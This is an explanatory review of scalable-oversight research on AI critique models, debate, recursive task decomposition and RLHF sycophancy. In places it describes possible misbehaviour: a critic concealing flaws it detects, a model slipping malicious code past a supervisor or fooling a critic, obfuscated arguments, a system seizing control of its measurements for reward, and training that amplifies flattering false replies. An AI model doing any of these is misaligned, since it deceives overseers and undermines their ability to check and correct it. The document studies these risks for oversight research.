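People already understand short texts well, and OpenAI acknowledged in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that topic-based summarization is "not actually a difficult task" and takes people only about 10 minutes to evaluate. Saunders and colleagues warned that their positive results might not carry over to the tasks recursive reward modeling is meant for, which are ones that people struggle with. Harder tasks leave more room for help, but they may also make the critiques harder to check.

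There was also no objective way to judge which summaries were good. Some critiques that labelers adopted were trivial, and a short summary can always leave something out. One labeler without help gave a one-sentence summary of asynchronous programming full marks. Another, with help, lowered the rating to 5 because the summary did not explain how tasks free up the processor while they wait. Both judgments are reasonable, depending on how much detail the reader wants. On subjective tasks, people may disagree too much for any answer to satisfy everyone.

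Labelers agreed with one another about 75% of the time when they compared two critiques, no more often than when they compared two answers. This is some evidence against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than answers. It is not decisive, because two critiques can both be correct and labelers may only disagree about which matters more. Judging whether a single critique is true may be much easier than comparing two.

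Saunders and colleagues tested only part of recursive reward modeling. They showed that critiques changed people's evaluations and improved them in the case of hidden flaws, but they did not train a summarizer on the new evaluations to see whether it wrote better summaries. OpenAI nevertheless cited the 50% increase in its August 2022 plan for alignment research. In the long term, the company wanted assistants to do all of the intellectual work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences.

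A researcher who had previously worked with the team thought this was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output on a realistic task, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach works. He or she considered the hidden flaws the cleanest test. A skeptic of OpenAI's wider plan objected that a model could try to fool the critic just as it might try to fool a person. The experiment has little bearing on that objection, because people wrote the misleading summaries to deceive other people, and nobody had trained a model to fool the critic.

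Leike was more enthusiastic, calling the result "surprisingly strong" for a model no better than people at an easy task. It made him more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He thought the explanation might be that labelers "aren't actually that careful", or that even models of limited ability are good at noticing random flaws. Saunders and colleagues also described their models as a way to make labelers more careful, since the critic had learned from the same group of people it was helping. If carelessness explains most of the improvement, a second labeler might have helped just as much, at greater expense. On a task where even careful people miss a flaw, the model would have few human-written critiques of that flaw to imitate.

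## Whether the critique model reported the flaws it could detect (2022)

The assistance experiment measured whether critiques helped labelers, but not whether the model had mentioned every flaw it could detect. In HCH, Hugh can expect a copy of himself to tell him about any problem it notices. A trained model, however, might correctly rate a summary as poor but write a critique about something trivial. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing the model's critiques with its own judgments of whether answers had flaws.

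### Critiques of a model's own answers

The researchers trained five models of differing ability, had each one critique its own summaries, and asked labelers whether the critiques were helpful. Larger models should be better at finding flaws, but their summaries also have fewer obvious ones, so it was not clear that they would do better. Labelers found nothing to criticize in less than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the best models'.

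Larger models' critiques of their own summaries were still helpful more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which labelers had found a flaw. As the models got larger, their ability to criticize improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always be true. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks, and they did not know whether it would hold after both the summarizer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

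A model can write more helpful critiques and still leave out many of the flaws it can detect. To measure how many it left out, the researchers needed a way to compare its ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them.

### Three abilities on one scale

They distinguished three abilities:

- generation (G), or writing an answer
- discrimination (D), or telling whether an answer has flaws
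- critique (C), or stating a flaw in a way that a person can recognize.

The researchers measured discrimination by the model's critiqueability score, which is the probability it gives that an answer has a flaw. This score is hard to compare directly with a written critique, so they used best-of-N sampling, in which each was used to choose among N answers that the model had written to the same question. They took better chosen answers as a sign of a stronger ability.

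The baseline, generation, is an answer chosen at random. To measure discrimination, the researchers chose the answer with the lowest critiqueability score. To measure critique, they had the model write one critique of each answer, and a person judged whether it was valid and how severe the flaw was. They then chose the answer with the least severe flaw, counting invalid critiques as the least severe. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers chosen by discrimination and those chosen by critique.

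The example below uses two summaries of the passage about Yafa, the girl whose father was taken away by soldiers. The critiques and severities come from the assistance experiment, but the discriminator scores are invented.

| | Soldiers came for her father (true) | Soldiers came for her mother (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator score | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Model's critique | It should mention that she ran upstairs for her father's gloves | They took her father, not her mother |
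| Severity, according to a labeler | Medium | Critical |

Both methods choose the true summary. D chooses it because 0.45 is lower than 0.70, and C chooses it because a medium flaw is less severe than a critical one. If both critiques had been about the missing gloves, the discriminator would still choose correctly, but the critiques would give a person no reason to prefer either summary. Enough pairs like this would produce a positive gap.

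Saunders and colleagues mainly used N = 2. One of their measures was the win rate, or how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing at random gives 50%, but even a perfect choice cannot reach 100%. If the ordinary answer is a random one of the same N answers, there is a 1/N chance that it is the chosen answer itself, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the chosen answer wins:

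highest win rate = (1 − 1/N) + ½ × (1/N) = 1 − 1/(2N)

For N = 2, the highest possible win rate is 75%. A method that picks the better of two answers with probability a has a win rate of ¼ + a/2, so a 60% win rate means it chose correctly 70% of the time. The actual maximum for summaries was a little below 75% because labelers sometimes called two answers equally good.

Measuring how often the discriminator is right would have been simpler, but the result would depend on how many flawed answers each model writes. The discriminator could also raise its score by recognizing difficult questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

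### Where the gap appeared

Besides summarization, the researchers used four artificial tasks on which a program could check both answers and critiques. In 3-SAT, for example, a model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula is true.

| Task | What a valid critique identifies | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A flaw that labelers accept | Positive |
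| 3-SAT | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE (two multiple-choice questions about a text) | The wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |

The main results list a negative gap only for addition and RACE, and an appendix adds alphabetical order. On summarization, larger models were better at both discriminating and critiquing, but the gap between the two stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On most of the artificial tasks, the discriminator's advantage may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE the trend was the opposite.

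A negative gap is more likely to mean that C gets help from whoever checks the critiques than that the model can describe flaws it can't detect. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 twice and gets 1,405,629, which is right, and 1,505,629, which is wrong. The model has to write a critique of each answer. The checking program rejects any critique of the right answer, because it is false, but accepts a critique that says the sixth digit from the right in the wrong answer should be 4. C then picks the right answer even if the model was equally unsure of both critiques.

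Saunders and colleagues suspected that the gap would become positive on these tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They also considered the outside check a real advantage of involving a person.

Answers chosen by either method were generally better than random ones, except where a model could not do the task at all. This is encouraging for critiques as a source of training feedback, but they may have become less reliable under more selection. On summarization, choosing the best answer by critique severity worked better with four answers than with two, but may have worked worse with eight than with four. The measurements were noisy, but if the decline is real, it resembles what Stiennon and colleagues found when they optimized too heavily against a reward model.

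### What the gap could mean

OpenAI concluded that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The measurement cannot show whether the models were unable to state these problems or just didn't, and part of the gap may not come from unstated knowledge of flaws.

Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The discriminator's score covers every possible flaw in an answer, while C depends on a single critique, which may describe the wrong flaw. Saunders and colleagues therefore tried showing a person either eight critiques of each answer or only the one with the highest helpfulness score out of eight. Both changes improved the choice of summaries, and showing all eight helped more. So the model could describe some of the flaws that its first critique had missed. Even with eight critiques, the choices still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

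The discriminator may also rely on cues that are not flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognize which labeler an answer came from by its style and have learned that some labelers' answers attract more criticism. The models learned to write from these labelers, so their summaries could carry traces of the same styles. A discriminator that uses such a cue will often be right without finding anything useful for a critic to report. The artificial tasks have no such cue, which is one reason the researchers expected the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks.

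The way summaries were judged also favored the discriminator. The discriminator had learned to predict whether labelers would find flaws, and people from the same pool judged which summaries were better. If these labelers tend to miss the same kind of mistake, a discriminator that also misses it will look accurate.

None of this is evidence that the critic concealed flaws, since its supervised training never rewarded it for keeping quiet. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that a model can state a flaw but withholds it under particular conditions, such as when the critique would lower its own reward. A gap of zero would not prove honesty either. The model also produces the discriminator's score, so a flaw missing from both the score and the critique does not show up in the gap.

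Training on the discriminator's scores alone, without critiques, could work for short summaries, where people can usually recognize a good answer. On harder tasks, the discriminator learns from people who cannot see the flaws. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labelers would mark code containing it as safe, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic trained to write critiques that people can verify might still point out the vulnerability. The researchers called this argument highly speculative.

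A weak critic is dangerous for the same reason. If a model can write bad answers whose flaws no critique exposes, people will reward those answers, and further training will produce more of them.

### Revising answers with and without critiques

A critique that identifies a real flaw should also help the model fix it. Saunders and colleagues compared revisions based on a critique with direct revisions, in which the model was asked to improve its answer without one. One summary described a 1997 cricket tournament in Sharjah and named the three teams. Given a critique that the summary should mention the winners, the model added that Sri Lanka had won. It made exactly the same addition in the direct revision.

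In the main test, the model kept a revision only if its own critiqueability score was better for the new version. The larger models' revisions were better than their original answers, while the smallest models' revisions were little or no better. When the researchers kept every critique-based revision from small models, the results were exceptionally poor.

For large models, revisions based on a critique appeared to be better than direct ones, but only if the model first wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Those extra critiques take computation that the model could spend in other ways:

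| Use of the extra computation | Result |
|---|---|
| Write 8 critiques, then revise using the best | Better than a single direct revision |
| Write 8 new answers and keep the best | About as good as using the best critique |
| Write 8 direct revisions and keep the best | Possibly better than using the best critique |

The second row mildly surprised the researchers, because a revision sometimes has to start from a bad answer, while a new answer doesn't. The third row suggests that the model can use much of what it can detect without stating it, as it did with the cricket summary. That is less useful to a person supervising the model, who gets a better answer but no explanation of what was wrong with the previous one.

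The researcher who had previously worked with the team found the refinement results suggestive, but thought a win rate of about 60% over the original answers was too small to rule out explanations other than good critiques.

### A debate with two steps

The gap also matters for debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

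Saunders and colleagues considered a two-step version in which one model answers, another critiques the answer, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique is not helpful. To estimate how well this might work, they used the helpfulness score in place of the person's judgment. Their largest model wrote critiques of pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and they chose the summary whose best critique had the lower score.

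This method chose the honest summary more often as the number of critiques grew, but it never did as well as the critiqueability score and seemed to level off below it. One likely reason is that the helpfulness score does not distinguish a small omission from a critical error. Both critiques of the summaries about Yafa are helpful, but the model scored the complaint about the missing gloves 0.77 and the correction about her mother 0.74, so the method would choose the false summary.

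Saunders and colleagues expected a model trained to predict severity to do better. They also noted that summarization is an unfavorable test for debate, because labelers' mistakes on an easy task are mostly occasional carelessness, which averages out over a large training set. Debate should help more where people are wrong in a consistent direction. However, they thought recursive reward modeling might be easier to get working in early experiments, because a person can look through several critiques and ignore the poor ones.

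### The analogy with complexity theory

The argument for going beyond a single critique comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They allowed the models unlimited computing power.

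| What the person does | Condition for a "yes" | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates answers for the model to imitate | H(q) | P |
| Evaluates an answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Judges a critique y of the answer | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judges a critique z of the critique | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | ∃x ∀y ∃z … | PSPACE |

P contains the problems the program can solve by itself, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check. Each further round of criticism may make harder problems solvable. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

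Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 172 primes below 1,024, and 97 of them are below 512. Suppose a model answers 173. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and if it gives 97 for the lower half, it has to give 76 for the upper half instead of 75. Its opponent disputes the upper count, so the model has to split that half, and so on. After ten halvings, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. HCH could answer the same question by exploring the whole tree of ranges, while the debate follows one branch.

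The result holds only if the opponent finds a successful critique whenever one exists. A positive discriminator-critique gap suggests that a model may detect that an answer is wrong and still fail to find such a critique. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power with protocols in which the side with the correct answer has the advantage even if its strategies must run in limited time.

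The judge must also be right about the single step that decides the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge may need to consult very little of the debate, because the number of queries grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves the judge time but doesn't make their judgment more reliable. Irving and colleagues worried that people favor arguments for what they already believe, and doubted that a debate about one line of evidence can always settle a question that requires weighing many. They said that whether people judge well enough was an empirical question.

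Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people find critiquing a critique easier than critiquing an answer. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions. Others then answered the same questions after comparing two earlier answers, and still others did so after also comparing two critiques of those answers. Accuracy on high-school mathematics rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%.

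Part of this improvement comes from the extra work behind each later answer. Majority votes using about the same total effort reached 82% for the original answers and 87% for the critiques. On the other four tasks, critiques of critiques beat the better of these votes by at most one question in 64. So the evidence that the extra level of critique itself helps comes mostly from mathematics. The language models that Wen and colleagues tested gained little from criticizing their own answers and often did no better than on their first attempt.

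### Problems a model cannot put into words

Saunders and colleagues warned that their approach assumes a model can explain its reasons. If the model cannot put a problem into words, the approach cannot expose the bad answer, and they thought this might be a core difficulty of alignment. The gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it reports could stay large even after much more work on critique models.

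People have the same limitation. Almost anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but few could explain why a particular cat is not a dog. Someone may also see that a smile looks insincere without being able to say why. In such cases an honest assistant can report that something seems wrong, but can't give a reason that another person could check. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to amplification in 2018, arguing that much of intelligence never appears in words.

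The researchers wanted a model to be able to explain why each poor answer is poor, a more modest goal than having it explain everything it has learned. They recommended studying how well critics can do this on tasks with known answers. Until a critic can do it, a person at a node may sometimes receive a bad score with no usable explanation, and must then either reject the answer because of the score alone or accept it without knowing what the model detected.

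## Stronger critics and deeper trees (2022–2026)

The models in the 2021 and 2022 experiments were weak by later standards. Christiano wrote in 2023 that his main regret about this line of research was working on it too early, with GPT-3. Researchers have since tried better models in each role: answering a person's questions, criticizing an answer, combining summaries and, most recently, choosing how to divide the task.

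### Questioning an unreliable model

Labelers in the book project could not ask the model below them anything. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants could chat with a model while answering multiple-choice questions. The AI company Anthropic had trained this model, which had 52 billion parameters, with RLHF to be helpful. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five.

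The experiment is a relaxed version of "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then judge their success against the experts' answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
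|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, so they were not just copying its answers. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, which gave them something close to a fresh copy of the model each time. On the stories, they asked the model for quotes and then looked for them in the text. This is the top of an HCH tree with one level below it, since the person divided the question and checked the replies, and the model answered the smaller questions.

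The conditions were favorable, though. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on questions with no known answer would not have that feedback. Participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, so the effect was probably small. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants, who did far better alone than the others and better than the model. The design calls for people who need help, but excluding these two made it harder to see cases where help is useless.

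Participants were also sometimes overconfident. When their combined vote reached maximum confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions. Some had accepted a confident, plausible claim they lacked the knowledge to check.

### Critics trained with RLHF

OpenAI's 2022 critique models learned only from human-written examples and judgments. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family. They trained it mainly to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

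Training a critic this way requires people to judge which of two critiques is better, and they often disagree. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one problem that a good critique should mention. They agreed more often when they had such a description, and critics trained without the altered code did much worse on automated tests.

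One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, which would also let through a file in a folder named "/safedir2". CriticGPT spotted this bug, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and said that all of its points had to be addressed. The researchers acknowledged that it had overstated the other problems.

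CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary use, although a person had already caught those mistakes once, so they were easier to find. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with particular software libraries. The researchers said that better reviewers surely exist, but these contractors were the people who supplied OpenAI's training data.

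CriticGPT was a clear improvement on the 2022 critic, whose comments were helpful less often than people's. Larger models and RLHF both contributed. The researchers estimated that without their critic training, a model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to detect inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. The two tendencies are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

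r(critique) + λ × number of problems listed

where r is the reward model's score and a larger λ favors longer critiques. They did not know which balance would be best for training. Finding out would have meant repeating the whole process of collecting feedback and training a model for each value of λ.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone, and much better than contractors without it. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors. The 2022 experiment had left open whether people would reject bad critiques. These contractors often did, but they kept some. They commonly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was to remove mistakes.

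The critic was also useful beyond code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. They judged the rest minor or mistaken. When a second labeler checked answers rated flawless without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

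In a harder experiment, the researchers paired two solutions to each of a set of difficult programming-competition problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions this hard to tell apart, while an early version of the critic got one attempt at finding the flaw.

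They also revisited the discriminator-critique gap by training a separate model to tell whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where this discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. In 2022, by contrast, the discriminator had seemed to detect flaws that the critic did not state. The researchers concluded that a discriminator's score is a poor measure of a model's knowledge, so a small gap would not have been very reassuring.

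### Critiquing the critiques

A second model can check a critic's claims, some of which may be false. Wen and colleagues found that human participants did better when they also had critiques to compare. In two tests, the researchers added another level of critique, and accuracy rose from 61% to 67% in English reading and from 91% to 94% in mathematics. Majority votes with about the same total effort reached at most 63% and 91%. The extra level may therefore have helped, but its advantage over majority voting was only two or three questions out of 64.

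The more important case for oversight is when the model is better at the task than the person judging it. Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, on which the language model Qwen2.5-72B beat the participants. The model wrote the answers and critiques, and people made the final judgment.

| Basis of the final answer | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Person, unaided | 44% | 34% |
| Model, unaided | 63% | 66% |
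| Person comparing two of the model's answers | 69% | 67% |
| Person who also read the model's critiques | 70% | 64% |
| Person who also read its critiques of those critiques | 66% | 72% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The further levels sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. In mathematics, people did slightly better than the model they were judging, which is encouraging because on their own they were right less than half the time. But Wen and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers for this experiment, and it might have been just as high.

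In the same study, models were poor judges of their own answers. On questions the models usually got wrong, when one of two earlier answers was right, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the right answer 55.5% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 only 42.3%. After two more rounds of critique, Qwen2.5 was right 52.3% of the time. When both earlier answers were wrong, it gave the right answer about 1% of the time. This is a serious weakness for a tree of copies, because a node that mostly repeats what it receives adds a level but no check. These models were small even in 2025, so the results are weak evidence about what the largest models can do.

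### Whether oversight needs HCH to be good

The case for amplification depends on HCH being good, because if a tree of careful people would reach bad conclusions, a model that reproduces the tree's answers perfectly will reach them too. In 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a plan to build a roughly human-level AI system for alignment research within four years. In an online discussion of the plan, Christiano pointed out that Leike's hopes for recursive reward modeling relied on "offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents" rather than on HCH being good.

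Leike explained this with the case of a capable model that tries to slip malicious code past a motivated human supervisor, who has help from an equally capable model. In his view, if the supervisor's side usually catches the code, people can use the first model's work. They need to show only that whoever checks the work has an advantage over whoever produced it, not that a vast tree of humans would answer every question wisely.

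One skeptic in the discussion asked who should bear the burden of proof for such a claim. In practice, critics of the AI companies had to produce convincing arguments against it. The skeptic thought the companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level researcher. If the method failed, the company might have a misaligned system, or be close to building one without knowing how to align it.

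Christiano thought it unlikely that debate or amplification would keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress. One obstacle he named was obfuscated arguments, in which a model argues at length for a false conclusion and even an equally capable opponent cannot find the faulty step. He saw little sign that this was a practical problem yet for systems modestly better than people. Leike did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, the task he cared about most.

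Christiano and Leike may have differed about when to evaluate a model's proposed actions. Christiano preferred to have people and models evaluate an action before anyone carries it out, but he thought Leike saw a larger role for running experiments and judging the results. Evaluating in advance is safer, but the overseer may reject good proposals whose benefits only the model can foresee. Judging by results avoids that problem, but a sufficiently capable system could then earn a high reward by taking control of the measurements.

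Researchers can test Leike's version of the argument, whereas nobody can build HCH. Results so far are mixed. CriticGPT had the advantage when contractors had inserted bugs into short pieces of code, but not on the competition problems, where the solutions came from many attempts and the critic had only one. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on how much computation each gets, and a company could give the critic more. But contractors who insert a few bugs are a weaker opponent than a model trained to get past a particular critic, so success against them does not meet the skeptic's demand. The person making the final decision also still has to recognize a correct critique, so even this version requires some of the judgment that Hugh needs in HCH.

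### Better models in the same tree

By 2023 the book summarizer's method no longer needed a specially trained model. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted general-purpose chat models to carry out each step. Their 100 books averaged 190,000 tokens, and they chose recently published ones to reduce the chance that the models had already seen summaries of them.

They compared the tree with a running summary, which the model updates after each passage and shortens when it gets too long. This gives every passage some context from everything before it, which the leaves of the 2021 tree lacked. Four experienced proofreaders then marked anything confusing in GPT-4's summaries, finding 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in those from the tree.

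The tree did better on every type of problem except contradictions, which were about equally common with both methods. The most common problem was a person or thing mentioned without explanation. Chang and colleagues thought the tree did better because each step is simpler. At each node the model only has to summarize or merge, while with a running summary it has to decide each time what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the rest.

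Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problems, which let them compare more models. The score is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found nothing confusing.

| Model | Passage length in tokens | Tree | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 2,048 | 72.4 | Could not do the task |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
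| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Better models wrote clearer summaries using the same tree. But the tree's advantage disappeared once Claude 2 could read 88,000 tokens at a time, enough to cover an average book in three passages. Part of the tree's earlier value had come from working around the model's short input limit.

Clarity is also only part of a good summary. The proofreaders preferred the tree's summaries overall by 54% to 44%, but they preferred the running summaries for detail by 83% to 11%. They had not read the books, so they could not tell whether the summaries were accurate. In summaries of one multigenerational family novel, Claude 2 named the wrong mother for a character, and GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. With long passages, Claude 2 left out the family's entire first generation. The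 2021 summaries had also mixed up characters and left out parts of the story. *FABLES* (2024) examined the accuracy and omissions of book-length summaries, which can only be judged by comparing the summaries with the books.

### Letting the model divide the task

All of these trees had a fixed plan, but in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) the model makes its own. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment instead of placing it in the model's input. The top model receives the text's length and a short excerpt, then writes a program, which might search for a name, cut the text at chapter headings and send each chapter to another model with a question. The environment runs the program and returns a shortened version of the output, and the top model continues until it has an answer.

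This removes an important limit of the 2021 tree. The model can search earlier chapters for an unfamiliar name, and it can ask a different question about each part instead of always asking for a summary.

Two of the tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, require attention to nearly every line of a long list. In OOLONG, the model has to classify the entries and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), far too many for the model to consider one by one in writing. But a program can have a model classify each entry and then form the pairs in code.

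Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the system could use. At depth 0, the top model can write programs but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also write programs and make their own calls. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls.

| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
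|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole input at once | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's context window could have held the pairs inputs several times over and the OOLONG inputs about twice, so division was no longer just a way around a length limit. GPT-5 also did better with more depth, especially on pairs. The case for HCH depends on this result, which Ought's experiments with people could not establish. However, the pairs result comes from only 20 questions, and on the 50 OOLONG questions, going from depth 1 to depth 3 produced only one more correct answer.

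Extra depth worsened the results of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on both tests. The model often made errors in its code, and at greater depths the models below it did too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found problems including redundant calls, broken output formats and very high token use. A deep tree seems to need nodes that are already reliable, because errors accumulate.

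Not every long task needs a tree. An ordinary coding agent with the input stored in a file scored 94% on finding a few facts in a large collection of documents and 64% on answering questions about a body of code. The recursive system scored 91% and 62% at depth 1. For these tasks, keeping the full text available seems to matter more than calling other models.

People still gave the system considerable help with dividing the work. Its instructions included sample programs, one of which goes through a book section by section to answer a question. These examples greatly improved both GPT-5's first attempt at dividing the work and its final score on OOLONG, even when they were unrelated to the task. Without an additional warning, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks.

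On a test of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% directly, 51% with the recursive system, and 66% when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, the model divided badly without hints, and its score fell from 26% to 6% when it used the system. With hints, it rose to 32%. On the logic problems, the system raised its score from 54% to 87% without hints. A model can now divide tasks more flexibly than the fixed program used in 2021, but it does not yet do so reliably on every kind of problem.

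Training may help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model doing the top model's job on unrelated tasks, and its scores improved by a median of 28%. They trained it only for this role because it had already been trained to answer ordinary requests, and subquestions are much like those. Christiano and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2018 with H′, the model that stood in for the person, but H′ was to learn from a person's examples. Zhang and colleagues used examples from another model, filtered by that model's benchmark scores.

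*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to recurse. The model opens a separate context for a subproblem, where it sees only that subproblem, and either solves it or divides it again. It returns only the answer, so the level above, like a person in HCH, doesn't see the work behind it.

The four main tasks in *Recursive Language Models* specify what the model should look for, such as a fact, a category or a kind of pair. None of them asks for a summary of a book, and a request for one would not specify what to look for. A model with the whole book in storage could search for a detail such as the muddy boot once the ending had shown that it mattered, but it could not search in the same way for a theme that no character ever states.

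## Whether training on human approval produces honest helpers (2022–2026)

A node in a tree usually receives the replies from below but not the work behind them, so it depends on helpers to report the truth even when people would prefer to hear something else. Neither of the early OpenAI studies tested this directly. The 2021 summarizer learned from people's preferences, but nobody checked whether it distorted the truth to satisfy them. The 2022 critic seemed not to mention some flaws it could detect, but its supervised training had never rewarded it for leaving them out. Most of the evidence comes from later work on chat assistants, which companies train on human approval at a much larger scale.

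### From a mild preference to a false reply

A reward model learns what labelers approve of, including any flaws they fail to notice. Suppose a helper has to tell a town whether its lake is safe for swimming, based on a lab's test of ten water samples. Nine were clean, and the lab couldn't test the tenth because its bottle had leaked. The helper might write "All the samples were clean" or "Nine samples were clean, and the lab couldn't test the tenth". Labelers who skim the lab's report prefer the first reply in 60% of comparisons, because it is shorter and more definite.

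A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens to such a gap if RLHF reaches its theoretical optimum. For two possible replies and a KL penalty of strength β, their result comes down to

odds of the false reply after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / β)

If the model wrote both replies equally often at first and β is 0.2, the odds of the false reply rise from 1 to about 7.6. The model then writes the false reply 88% of the time, although labelers preferred it only 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the model writes it 98% of the time.

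The reply then goes to a second node, which has to determine whether the lake is safe. The labeler who judges this node's answer sees the reply but not the lab's report. If all the samples were clean, "The lake is safe" is a better answer than "Test the water again", so the labeler prefers it. The reward model therefore learns to favor the wrong conclusion, even though the labeler made no mistake. Asking several copies of the helper doesn't solve the problem either, since a majority of three independent replies would be false 96% of the time.

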